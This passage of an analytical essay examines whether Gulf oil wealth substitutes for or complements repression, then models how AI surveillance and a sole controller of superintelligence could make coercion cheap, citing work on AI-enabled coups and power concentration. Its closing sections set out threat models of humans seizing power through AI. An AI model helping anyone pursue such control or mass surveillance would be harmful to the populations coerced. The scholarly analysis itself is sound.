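The main weakness is the measure of spending. In national accounts, government consumption includes the salaries of soldiers and police but excludes cash transfers and construction. The 60,000 interior ministry posts in the 2011 Saudi packages would count as spending, but the 500,000 promised homes would not. The Citizen Account would not count either. A ruler who replaced policemen with cash payments could therefore appear in these data to have cut both spending and repression.

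### Whether oil makes force more effective

Even if oil rulers use no more force than others, the same force might achieve more. Girod, Stewart and Walters (2018), in *Mass protests and the resource curse*, argue that this is why some dictators can end protests with violence while others provoke larger protests. In their account, a ruler with oil can better withstand the criticism that a crackdown brings at home and abroad, and protesters go home when they see that he can continue the crackdown indefinitely. Data on mass protest campaigns around the world from 1945 to 2006 supported the argument.

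The study by Girod and colleagues gives the clearest cross-country support for the view that welfare and repression are complements, since it identifies a way in which oil makes coercion work better. But the benefit may come from oil itself and not from welfare. Foreign governments may tolerate a crackdown because they want the oil, even if none of the income reaches the public. The study contrasts Bahrain in 2011, where repression succeeded, with Egypt and Tunisia, where it backfired. But Bahrain had help from Saudi soldiers and Emirati police, so the example partly reflects the effect of its neighbours' oil.

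In a 2004 study of 107 developing countries between 1960 and 1999, the political scientist Benjamin Smith found that regimes with more oil survived longer even after he controlled for repression. This weakens the case that repression fully explains why oil regimes last, but it does not contradict Girod and her co-authors. Smith controlled for the amount of repression a regime used, so if the same amount works better in an oil state, some of its contribution would still appear in his results as an effect of oil.

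Studies disagree on whether oil income affects how often people protest. *Buying Quiescence* covers 153 autocratic countries between 1971 and 2016 and finds no statistical link between reliance on oil or mineral income and mass mobilisation for democracy. *Curving the Resource Curse* (2020) finds that low oil and gas revenue makes nonviolent resistance more likely to begin, while high revenue makes it less likely.

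Both findings could be right, because if protest rises and then falls as oil income grows, a method that tests for a steady increase or decrease may find neither. Reliance on oil also differs from oil wealth, since a populous country can depend almost wholly on oil and still have little per person to distribute. The six Gulf states mostly have high oil income per person, and *Curving the Resource Curse* predicts less resistance at that level. Its finding cannot show whether people there stay at home because they are satisfied or because they are afraid.

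In *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, Smith and Waldner attribute some of the disagreement in this field to researchers' choices. Researchers may take the theory to mean that oil prevents democracy or that it keeps autocracies in power longer, and they can choose among several measures, data sets and statistical models. This point applies especially to repression, because governments try to hide it.

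### Jobs and police in the small, rich states

Ali and Elbadawi (2012), in *The Political Economy of Public Sector Employment in Resource Dependent Countries*, make the best case that Gulf wealth reduces coercion. They argue that oil rulers with few citizens prefer to give them public jobs, while those with many citizens and less oil per person rely more on security forces.

In their model, citizens revolt unless they can expect as much from state jobs as from a revolt. For example, if democracy would be worth $10,000 to each citizen and a revolt has a 50% chance of success, the ruler has to provide jobs worth $5,000 per citizen. A security force that cuts the chance of success to 10% reduces the required amount to $1,000 per citizen. But the force could seize power itself, so the ruler must pay it a share of the oil income, say 20%, to keep it loyal.

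If oil brings in $15,000 per citizen, the security force costs $3,000 and the remaining jobs cost $1,000. The ruler chooses the security force because the $4,000 total is less than the $5,000 that jobs alone would cost. At $30,000 per citizen, the force costs $6,000 and the total rises to $7,000, so he chooses jobs alone. A richer ruler is less repressive in this example because the cost of coercion rises with oil income. In the earlier example of the hundred opponents, a larger budget did not empty the prisons because jailing someone always cost the same.

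Ali and Elbadawi support the argument with averages for 2000 to 2007. The last column shows the index of four abuses, but here 8 means the least repression.

| State | Oil and gas rent per citizen | Public-sector wages per citizen | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qatar | $40,446 | $11,900 | 6.8 |
| Kuwait | $25,007 | $8,100 | 5.9 |
| UAE | $15,556 | $9,200 | 6.4 |
| Bahrain | $8,584 | $3,500 | 5.9 |
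| Saudi Arabia | $8,239 | $3,900 | 4.5 |
| Oman | $6,975 | $2,100 | 7.3 |

The median Gulf state scored 6.1, compared with 2.8 for six Arab oil producers with larger populations (Iraq, Algeria, Syria, Egypt, Sudan and Yemen). The two groups faced very different levels of threat, so the gap is weaker evidence that welfare and repression are substitutes than it first appears. Iraq and Sudan had wars on their own territory during these years, and Algeria was still fighting an Islamist insurgency.

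Population also distorts the comparison, because the index is based on the number of abuses, not the rate per person. Fifty cases of an abuse in a year count as frequent in any country, so Egypt, with more than 70 million people, would reach that number at a much lower rate than Qatar. The index also leaves out spyware, travel bans and the removal of citizenship, so a state that relies on them scores better.

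In these figures, oil income and repression are almost unrelated within the Gulf. Oman had the least oil income per citizen and the best score. Kuwait had nearly three times Bahrain's income and the same score. If wealth were the main reason for restraint, the six states should be closer to the order the model predicts.

The model also predicts that the richest rulers will have no security apparatus, but every Gulf ruler has one. In data from countries around the world, Ali and Elbadawi found that public wages rose by about 10 cents for each extra dollar of oil income. They also found that higher oil income and more repression each made a change of regime less likely. These results support the claim that rulers use oil to create jobs. However, Ali and Elbadawi did not test statistically whether oil income reduces repression, which is the most important part of the argument here.

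### What happens when oil income falls

Critics of the rentier theory point out that the Gulf's ruling families were in power before the oil income arrived, so a link between oil and authoritarian rule there need not mean that one caused the other (Kubinec and Milner 2024, *Taxes in the Time of Revolution*). Oil may only have helped rulers who were already authoritarian to stay in power longer. Studies that follow a country as its oil income changes are less open to this objection because they compare the country with its own past.

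In *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* (2022), Andersen, Hamang and Ross followed 36 countries from ten years before their oil production per person peaked until twenty years after. The sample includes all the Gulf states except Kuwait. They treated the timing of each peak as close to random because it depends on geology and many separate decisions about oilfields, which make it hard to predict.

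Before the peak, democracy scores in these countries followed the general trend among oil producers. Fifteen years after the peak, they were about 9 points above that trend on a 100-point scale. Government revenue had fallen by about 10% of GDP within ten years of the peak, and pro-democracy protests had increased. Killings and torture by government agents did not change for the first decade and then declined sharply.

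This is an unusually useful test because rulers had less money for benefits for reasons that probably had little to do with their opponents. If benefits and coercion were simple substitutes, repression should have risen, but it didn't, even though more people were protesting. For the first ten years, the two seem to have been independent. Repression later fell, which could mean that oil money and coercion are complements, but by then elections had also become more competitive, and governments that face real elections usually kill and torture fewer people.

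The study provides weaker evidence about the Gulf. Production per person peaked in the UAE in 1972, in Qatar in 1973 and in Saudi Arabia in 1974. Oil prices roughly quadrupled in 1973 and 1974, so these governments grew much richer at the start of their supposed decline. Andersen and colleagues got similar results when they excluded 13 countries, including these three and Oman, where some other event coincided with the peak. The finding is therefore fairly robust, but it rests mainly on countries such as Mexico, Malaysia and Hungary. The study also measures only violence, so a government that had switched from torture to long prison sentences would appear to have become less repressive.

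The collapse of oil prices in the 1980s affected the Gulf more directly. A barrel cost $36.87 in 1980 and less than $20 in most years from 1986 to 1990. In *Pathways to instability*, Vlaskamp compared 29 oil-rich countries, including all six Gulf states, to see which combinations of conditions led to political instability. Every unstable country had little oil per person but depended heavily on it. Each also had widespread patronage, relatively generous public services or considerable political freedom.

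Generous services thus endangered governments that could not keep paying for them. Rulers with a lot of oil per citizen were better able to avoid cutting them. However, Vlaskamp measures instability, not repression, so his comparison cannot show whether rulers survived by arresting more people. He also had to classify each country as either having a feature or lacking it, which loses much of the difference between, say, Qatari and Bahraini welfare.

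### Whether benefits reduce the demand for change

Surveys can test whether people who receive benefits become less interested in political change, which national statistics don't measure. Kubinec and Milner ran an online experiment with 9,721 Algerians between April and July 2019, during the mass protests that had just driven out President Abdelaziz Bouteflika. They asked participants what they spent on fuel and taxed goods, then showed some of them how much more they would pay in Tunisia, a neighbouring democracy with little oil.

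People who learned how much the state was saving them rated its performance more highly, but on average they were no less willing to join protests. Wealthier people became less willing to protest and poorer people more willing. Kubinec and Milner link this difference to what each group wanted from the movement. The wealthy hoped for changes to political institutions and the poor wanted a fairer distribution of money, so a reminder of what they stood to lose discouraged mainly the wealthy from protesting.

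This is good evidence that the same person can be grateful for cheap fuel and still demand political change. It supports Caplan's doubt that universal benefits buy loyalty. But the experiment gave people information, not money, and it took place while millions of Algerians were already protesting. Taking away a Saudi's allowance could have a much larger effect than telling an Algerian about a subsidy.

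The political scientist Justin Gengler has conducted some of the few surveys of political attitudes in the Gulf. In Bahrain in 2009, he found that whether citizens were Sunni or Shia predicted their political opinions better than how well off they were. In Qatar, he and Jocelyn Sage Mitchell found that citizens' satisfaction depended both on how much they received and on whether they thought the state shared its wealth fairly. Kubinec and Milner cite that work as evidence that Gulf citizens resent a rentier state they see as corrupt or unequal.

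If people judge their benefits against their neighbours', raising everyone's salary may not satisfy anyone for long. The ruler would have to spend more each time to get the same support. A favour to one family or region could also create grievances in another, so a larger budget might not reduce the number of discontented people.

Gengler has also argued that Gulf rulers can win support more cheaply through fear of disorder than through benefits. Using surveys from Bahrain, Kuwait, Oman and Qatar, he found that citizens who cared most about security demanded less from their governments. Rulers therefore have an incentive to exaggerate dangers such as Iranian plots or sectarian violence, and it is strongest for those with the least money to give away. This could help explain why Bahrain's government blamed Iran for the 2011 uprising on so little evidence.

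In this argument, fear of disorder is a third tool beside welfare and coercion. It could also make coercion easier, because people who fear disorder may approve of arrests. But the surveys cannot easily establish whether the fear came before support for the government, because citizens who already trust the government are more likely to believe its warnings. Some of the dangers are also real, as the missile attacks of 2026 showed.

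### Surveys where criticism is a crime

All these findings depend on people giving honest answers. A Saudi who has read about Mohammed al-Ghamdi's 30-year sentence has little reason to tell a phone interviewer what he thinks of the crown prince. Those who distrust the government most may refuse to take part, and pollsters who need official permission may leave out the most important questions. High approval in such a survey could reflect gratitude, fear or the omission of sensitive questions.

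Fear can also create a false link between benefits and loyalty in survey data. Suppose that 40% of state employees and 40% of other citizens are dissatisfied with the ruler, but half of the dissatisfied employees hide it because they could lose their jobs. The survey would show 20% dissatisfaction among employees and 40% among everyone else. Researchers might mistake this for co-optation and conclude that state jobs make people content, when the jobs only gave employees a reason to hide their dissatisfaction.

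Random assignment partly solves this problem in the Algerian experiment. The people who saw the information about Tunisia should have been about as frightened, on average, as those who did not, so fear alone would not produce a difference between the two groups. Fear could still hide a difference if it made people unwilling to admit that they planned to protest.

Another technique, the list experiment, lets people answer without revealing their own opinion. Researchers show half the respondents four harmless statements and the other half the same four plus a sensitive one, such as "I am dissatisfied with the ruler". Everyone reports only how many statements they agree with. If the averages are 2.0 and 2.3, about 30% of people agree with the sensitive statement, but nobody can tell who they are.

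This protection makes the estimate less precise. With 1,000 respondents, the margin of error on that 30% would typically be about 12 percentage points in either direction. A survey this size could detect widespread hidden opposition, but not the small minority who want a share of power and whom Gulf governments are most likely to imprison.

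## Whether cheaper surveillance would end the need for generosity

A list experiment can estimate how many people oppose a ruler, but not who they are. Digital surveillance can sometimes identify them. In *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, the political scientist Xu Xu argues that a ruler with this information will jail more people and spend less on everybody else. If so, some of dictators' generosity comes from not knowing whom to arrest, and better surveillance could reduce benefits even for loyal citizens.

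### Paying everyone because the few are hard to find

Xu divides a ruler's potential opponents into radicals, who strongly oppose him, and moderates, whose support he can buy cheaply. The argument has five steps:

1. A successful protest needs both groups. Radicals organise it and moderates make it large.
2. People who fear punishment hide their opinions, so the ruler cannot tell radicals from moderates.
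3. Punishing people indiscriminately is a poor solution, because it damages the economy, brings foreign sanctions and may provoke more protest.
4. The ruler therefore provides benefits that everyone can use, such as schools and welfare. These do not win over the radicals, but they keep the moderates from joining them.
5. Once he can identify enough of the radicals, he jails them instead. Without them the moderates are unlikely to organise, so he has less reason to keep the moderates content.

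Xu also explains why the ruler would not buy off the radicals he finds. Their price is high, and neither side can trust the other, because the ruler could stop paying once the danger had passed and the radicals could take the money and organise anyway. Jamal Khashoggi turned down a job in Saudi Arabia out of similar distrust.

The fifth step differs from the example of the hundred opponents, where the ruler had to deal with each of the ninety moderates even after finding the ten radicals, so his cheapest policy cost 140 units. In Xu's theory, the ninety are harmless without the ten, so the ruler only needs to jail the ten, which costs 50 units. The theory is therefore weaker where discontented people can organise without leaders whom the police could arrest in advance.

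Surveillance can also reduce welfare without any arrests. Karpa, Klarl and Rochlitz (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data*, point out that surveillance makes both co-optation and repression more precise. Suppose the hundred opponents live among 900 people who would never oppose the ruler. Giving everyone a benefit of 1 unit would cost 1,000 units, while giving it only to the ninety moderates would cost 90. The 900 loyal people would lose their benefits because they were loyal. A ruler could hardly admit to this policy, because doing so would give everyone a reason to seem discontented.

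### The test on Chinese counties

Xu tested the theory on about 3,000 Chinese counties of around 500,000 residents each. A county government pays for both local policing and welfare from a limited budget, and its leaders' careers depend on keeping order. In 1998 China's Ministry of Public Security launched the Golden Shield Project, a police surveillance system. It reached some counties earlier than others, so Xu could compare counties that had the system with those that did not yet have it.

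The first phase gave the police databases of residents, tools for monitoring the internet, and identity checks in hotels, internet cafés and stations. An official in Sichuan told Xu that the system alerted the local police when someone on a police watch list, such as a person with a complaint against the local government, booked a ticket to Beijing. The police then sent officers to stop the traveller.

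About 40 prefectures, which are groups of counties, seem to have completed this phase by 2005, and some 280 finished later. Xu measured how much security spending rose after 2005 in counties that had the system and subtracted how much it rose in the others, which put the increase due to surveillance at 11.6%. This method could mislead if counties with more unrest got the system first. A second method, which accounts for each county's spending the year before, gave 3.6%. Xu treats the two figures as upper and lower limits. A third method, which gave more weight to counties whose earlier spending had changed in the same way, gave 6.9%.

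Security spending also pays for ordinary crime-fighting, so Xu counted political prisoners too, using 4,531 detentions between 2006 and 2017 from a US congressional commission's database of Chinese political prisoners. The second phase of the project added street cameras, and 660 pilot counties had them by 2012. The average county arrested 0.13 activists a year, or one every eight years. The cameras added about 0.1 arrests a year, which nearly doubled the rate. Across all the pilot counties, that is roughly 60 more arrests a year. This is a tiny number for a country of China's size, which is consistent with the theory's prediction that the government jails only a few people.

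The difference between the two groups of counties had disappeared by 2017. Xu suggests that the police may have run out of dissidents to arrest or that people may have learned to avoid surveillance, but the data cannot show which.

Welfare still grew in the counties with surveillance, but more slowly. The table gives the estimated effect of the first phase on each kind of spending, relative to what the county would otherwise have spent.

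| Spending | Effect per county |
|---|---|
| Security | 29 million yuan more (nearly $4 million at the time) |
| Welfare | 31 million yuan less |
| Agriculture | 10 million yuan less |
| Education | No reliable change |

The cameras had a more mixed effect on services. Pilot counties had 2.4% fewer hospital beds than the comparison predicted, but no detectable change in the number of welfare centres or school pupils. Xu also counts smaller grain harvests as a sign that these counties spent less on farming, though harvests would also shrink if a growing city built on its fields.

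A simpler explanation is that the counties spent more on police and had less left for welfare. Xu replies that the shortfall in benefits was about 60% larger than the increase in security spending, so the police budget cannot account for all of it. But the estimates are too imprecise to settle this, since the effect on welfare alone could plausibly be anywhere from 8 million to 54 million yuan. The study is good evidence that surveillance increased repression in China and fairly good evidence that it slowed the growth of welfare, but weaker evidence that local officials cut back on welfare because they no longer needed it.

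### Rulers who can afford both

Xu limits the theory to stable dictatorships without large resource rents, which excludes most of the Gulf. If tight budgets explain the Chinese result, a ruler with plenty of oil money might expand surveillance and leave welfare unchanged. In the example of the hundred opponents, a ruler with 1,000 units had 860 left after paying for the cheapest mix. Saving another 90 by abandoning the moderates would be worthwhile only if he had a better use for the money.

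Gulf rulers have other uses for money, including weapons and new cities, so savings matter to them. Bahrain comes closest to the states Xu had in mind. It bought spyware early and now taxes its citizens' purchases, but its debts are enough to explain the tax without Xu's theory.

Saudi Arabia partly fits the theory. Between 2016 and 2018 it raised prices that it had kept low for everyone, bought the Pegasus spyware and began arresting many more critics. But low oil prices led all six Gulf governments to cut fuel subsidies, regardless of how much their police could find out. The Saudi government also changed the form of its generosity by starting the Citizen Account, which pays cash to named recipients. Such payments suit a ruler whose police can tell him whose payment to stop.

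Better surveillance could therefore make some benefits less necessary for buying support and more useful for threatening people. For Gulf citizens this is an inference, since nobody has shown that officials use the Citizen Account to punish critics. If the inference is right, surveillance would encourage a ruler to replace low prices with payments to named people, though he might spend as much as before.

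### When coercion costs less than contentment

The ruler in Xu's model saves money by finding the right people to punish. Technology could also make it cheaper to control each person. Suppose the cost of watching and coercing each of the hundred opponents falls from 5 units to 0.5.

| Policy | Cost if coercion takes 5 units per person | Cost if it takes 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfy everyone | 590 | 590 |
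| Satisfy the ninety and coerce the ten | 140 | 95 |
| Coerce everyone | 500 | 50 |

At the lower price, the ruler does best to coerce all hundred people, and he no longer has a strategic reason to be generous to anyone. He switches when coercing a person becomes cheaper than the 1 unit that satisfies a moderate. While the cost falls from 5 to just above 1, he keeps paying the ninety moderates and saves money only on coercing the other ten. Surveillance could therefore become much cheaper for years with no visible effect on welfare. Real people differ in what would satisfy them, so the change would be more gradual than in the example, but the Gulf record so far could still be a poor guide to what happens later.

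Artificial intelligence (AI) is already lowering one part of this cost. Sania and colleagues write that AI dramatically reduces the money and labour needed for mass surveillance. Imprisonment is still expensive because of guards, cells and lost work, but a ruler who can see everything may not have to imprison many people.

Daymude, Axelrod and Forrest model this case in *Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship* (2025). An authority chooses how much dissent to tolerate, how closely to watch and how severely to punish. Each person has a desire to dissent, from 0 to 1, and a degree of boldness. The value of speaking freely is the product of the two, so someone with a desire of 0.5 and a boldness of 2 gains 1 from speaking. If the authority tolerates nothing and sees everything, a fixed penalty greater than 1 keeps this person silent. If the penalty is large enough to silence the person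 who gains most from speaking, nobody speaks and the authority never has to punish anyone.

A country like this would coerce people completely without holding any political prisoners. The result depends on people believing the threat of punishment, and on the model's assumption that the authority pays for the punishments it carries out but not for watching or threatening people. That assumption is unrealistic for any Gulf state, where even the cameras in Dubai or Mecca need staff to act on what they record.

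Daymude and colleagues also simulated an authority that begins with moderate policies and changes them in small steps, keeping each change that leaves it better off. If people in the model are willing to endure punishment early on, harsher policies leave the authority worse off, and it may never reach the extreme ones. A ruler who acquired total surveillance all at once would skip those early stages.

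Some evidence suggests that surveillance loses its effect on behaviour over time. Chen and Zhan (2025), in *Does Digital Surveillance Boost Citizen Compliance*, studied two Chinese pilot projects that coincided with national surveys. New surveillance made citizens significantly more compliant, but the effect faded, and strengthening the system did not restore it. Chen and Zhan attribute this to people getting used to the monitoring and lowering their estimate of the risk. This fading effect limits systems that record far more than the police can follow up. It might not apply to a system that responded to every violation, since people would then have no reason to think the risk was lower than they had feared.

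### A controller who needs nobody

The extreme case is a controller of superintelligence, a person or small group that alone commands AI systems far more capable than humans. Nobody has held this position, so any claim about how a controller would behave is an inference from theory and the behavior of much weaker rulers.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that states have served their people largely because they needed them. Citizens paid taxes, did the work and staffed the army and police. Soldiers could refuse to fire on a crowd, and even a totalitarian state needed people to run its security services. If AI takes over these tasks, a government can neglect its citizens or take away their liberties with less harm to itself. It might also predict unrest and stop it before it has any effect. The paper cites rentier states as governments that already depend less on their citizens.

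The Gulf states fit only half of this argument. They have not needed to tax their citizens much, and most have given them little say in government, but their citizens have not been left poor. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) wrongly says that most citizens of Saudi Arabia and Oman live in "abject poverty". Oman used its oil income to build schools and clinics, a policy Eibl and Hertog attribute to the threat of rebellion.

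If fear of rebellion made Gulf rulers generous, their welfare systems are no evidence that a controller without that fear would build one, which makes the outlook worse for people living under a controller. Oil freed the rulers from depending on taxpayers, but their subjects could still rebel and their soldiers could still change sides. Superintelligence could remove both dangers for a controller.

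Ali and Elbadawi's model of public jobs leads to the same conclusion. The richest rulers in the model prefer creating jobs to keeping a security force only because the force demands a share of the oil income to stay loyal. An automated force needs no share, so coercion with a few jobs would be cheaper than jobs alone at any level of income. If the force also makes a successful revolt impossible, the ruler does not need to provide any jobs.

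Some Gulf benefits would lose their purpose if a controller had machines to enforce orders. Qatar's 2011 pay rises, for example, favoured military officers, and such a controller would have no officers to keep happy.

### Generosity at almost no cost

None of this proves that a controller would be ungenerous. A person may give without needing anything in return, particularly when giving costs them little. *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* (2026), by the AI safety writer Seth Herd, makes this case about artificial superintelligence (ASI). Herd argues that most people give little to strangers, but few give nothing. A controller could make everyone richer than a king at no noticeable cost, so even slight benevolence would be enough.

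Herd adds that past rulers mostly caused suffering because they wanted land or labour, feared losing power, or did not understand the effects of their policies. A secure ruler with superintelligent advice would have none of these reasons. Herd puts the chance of a good or very good outcome at 90 to 99%, but stresses how uncertain the estimate is. The historical support is thin, as one of Herd's main examples, the treatment of Russian serfs, rests entirely on answers from two AI models.

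Herd debated the question with a pseudonymous writer, cousin_it, in *How risky would it be to make powerful AI obey one...* (2026). Cousin_it argues that rulers have usually treated people worse when those people were less able to hold them to account. King Leopold II of Belgium, for example, was good to the Belgians while he was horrific to the Congolese. Rulers can also mistreat people whose labour they don't need, as the early United States did with Native Americans. Someone who controlled powerful AI and enjoyed being generous might also prefer other recipients, including new creatures made to his taste.

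Leopold is a useful example because he treated two populations differently, so his character cannot explain the difference. But he wanted rubber from the Congo, and American settlers wanted land, so neither case shows what a ruler does when he has no material reason to harm anyone. Cousin_it also argues that rival controllers would compete, and that those who shared least would win. This objection is serious if several people command such systems, but not if only one does.

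Suppose superintelligence cuts the cost of material benefits and of coercion to a thousandth of the lower prices above. In the example of the hundred opponents, satisfying a moderate would then cost 0.001 units and coercing anyone would cost 0.0005. Coercing all hundred would cost 0.05 units, while satisfying the ninety moderates and coercing the other ten would cost 0.095. A ruler with 1,000 units would never notice the difference, so almost any goodwill would lead him to pay the ninety. Herd's argument is convincing on this point.

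It does not work as well for the ten, who want a share of power, because better technology produces more goods but no more power to share. If it still takes 50 units to satisfy each of them, satisfying all ten takes 500, half of everything the ruler has. The goodwill that makes the ninety rich is far too weak to make him give up that much. Cheap generosity and cheap surveillance could therefore leave a controller with a population much like the Gulf's citizens, most of them well provided for and a few coerced.

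### Whether a secure ruler would still repress

A controller can also leave the ten alone. If they cannot harm him, he can let them write and protest as they like. Tom Davidson, who studies the risk of AI-enabled coups, makes the related point in Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025) that someone who already leads the world and has material abundance has "less instrumental reason to mess others around", and might behave better once in power. By the definitions used for the Gulf, such a ruler faces no threat, so neither welfare nor coercion helps him survive.

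The argument applies most strongly to violence. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), a podcast interview, Davidson says that a president with a loyal robot army would probably use no more force than he needed, even while taking power, because he would want people to keep seeing him as legitimate. His drones would send protesters home instead of shooting them, and he would dismiss or jail officials who refused to go along.

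Surveillance is different because a controller may be safe only as long as he keeps watching, since someone else could build a rival AI or a new weapon. Herd argues that if many people had powerful AI, preventing this would take close monitoring of computing and manufacturing sites everywhere. A sole controller who wanted to remain the only one would need similar monitoring, even if he were kind, and would have to stop anyone he caught. He would see no threats because he was coercing people, so he could not safely conclude from their absence that coercion had become unnecessary.

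Rulers also punish people who do not endanger them. Qatar jailed a poet when it faced no large protests, and Saudi Arabia prosecuted Mohammed al-Ghamdi, who had almost no readers. Both governments may have wanted to deter others, which a secure controller would not need to do. But the Emirati ban on mocking the state suggests rulers also care about their dignity. A reader of Herd's debate with cousin_it objected that physically safe people still care what others think of them, and that a dictator might reshape the culture to stay well regarded. Herd agreed this was a concern but thought the easiest way to win approval would be to give people what they wanted.

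One risk Herd lists is a controller who acts against particular people or cultural changes because this seems "a small price to pay for an otherwise-utopia". Great generosity could make such coercion easier to excuse for the ruler and the many people who benefit.

Much then depends on who gains control. Wintrobe's tinpot dictator would have little reason to bother a critic who could not remove him, while his totalitarian dictator would use whatever the machines made possible. Davidson expects that people who seize power are more likely than others to be self-obsessed, vengeful or sadistic. Herd thinks security would improve most rulers over time, but gives a 1 to 10% chance that neither safety nor good advice could change the person in control.
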